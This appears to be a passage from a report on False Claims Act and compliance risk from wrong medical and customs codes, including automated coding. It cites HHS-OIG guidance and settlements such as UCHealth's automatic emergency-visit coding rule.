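An organization that finds wrong codes may have a legal duty to correct them. In February 2026, HHS-OIG updated its compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage, a program of private health plans that the US government pays more to cover sicker patients. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), this was the first update in 27 years, and HHS-OIG expects wider oversight of AI. JD Supra's *OIG’s New Medicare Advantage Program Compliance Guidance* reports that HHS-OIG recommends rigorous accuracy checks, including AI analysis of the data doctors submit. HHS-OIG is also concerned about software prompts that encourage doctors to add diagnoses unrelated to the patient's care.

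The law firm Frier Levitt argues that a provider who learns that a code is unsupported can't leave it in place, and that a review program can't look only for codes that bring in more money. In October 2026, the AIDS Healthcare Foundation agreed to pay $1.44 million to resolve allegations that it had submitted false or invalid diagnosis codes or failed to delete them, according to the Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026). The False Claims Act penalizes people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. The case shows the risk of completing an audit like the one above without correcting the old claims, although it was not about AI.

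The enforcement cases closest to AI coding involve simpler software. Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* of November 2024, the Colorado hospital group UCHealth paid $23 million over an automatic rule for emergency visits. Except in visits of less than an hour, some of its hospitals assigned CPT code 99285, for the most serious and resource-intensive visits, whenever staff had checked a patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient was there. A patient who stayed three hours and had four checks would get the code, however minor the illness.

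The government alleged that UCHealth knew the rule was wrong. Its own coders had complained many times, and Medicare reports repeatedly identified it as a high outlier for code 99285. UCHealth did not admit liability. The code is real, so a lookup would have accepted all of these claims. An audit that sorted errors by code might have found the pattern quickly, because a single rule was responsible.

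Rose (2025) describes another multimillion-dollar settlement, in a case where a medical record contained preprogrammed text that the treating physician had not written. Fortune (2024) reported a whistleblower lawsuit that targeted the coding software of Aledade, a company that works with primary care practices. None of these cases is known to have involved codes chosen by a language model.

Lawyers expect that to change. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million* suggests that enforcement may turn to data analytics and AI tools. McGuireWoods' *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026) argues that the main risk lies in how an organization uses the software, for example without human oversight or audits, or while ignoring warning signs. Under that view, a single invented code carries less legal risk than a known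 pattern of wrong codes.

Customs brokers and importers also have reason to audit their models. The largest False Claims Act settlement ever over customs duties, for more than half a billion dollars, came in the first half of 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The settlement has no known connection to AI, but the same law would apply to an importer who underpaid duties by knowingly continuing to use a model that assigned the wrong tariff codes.
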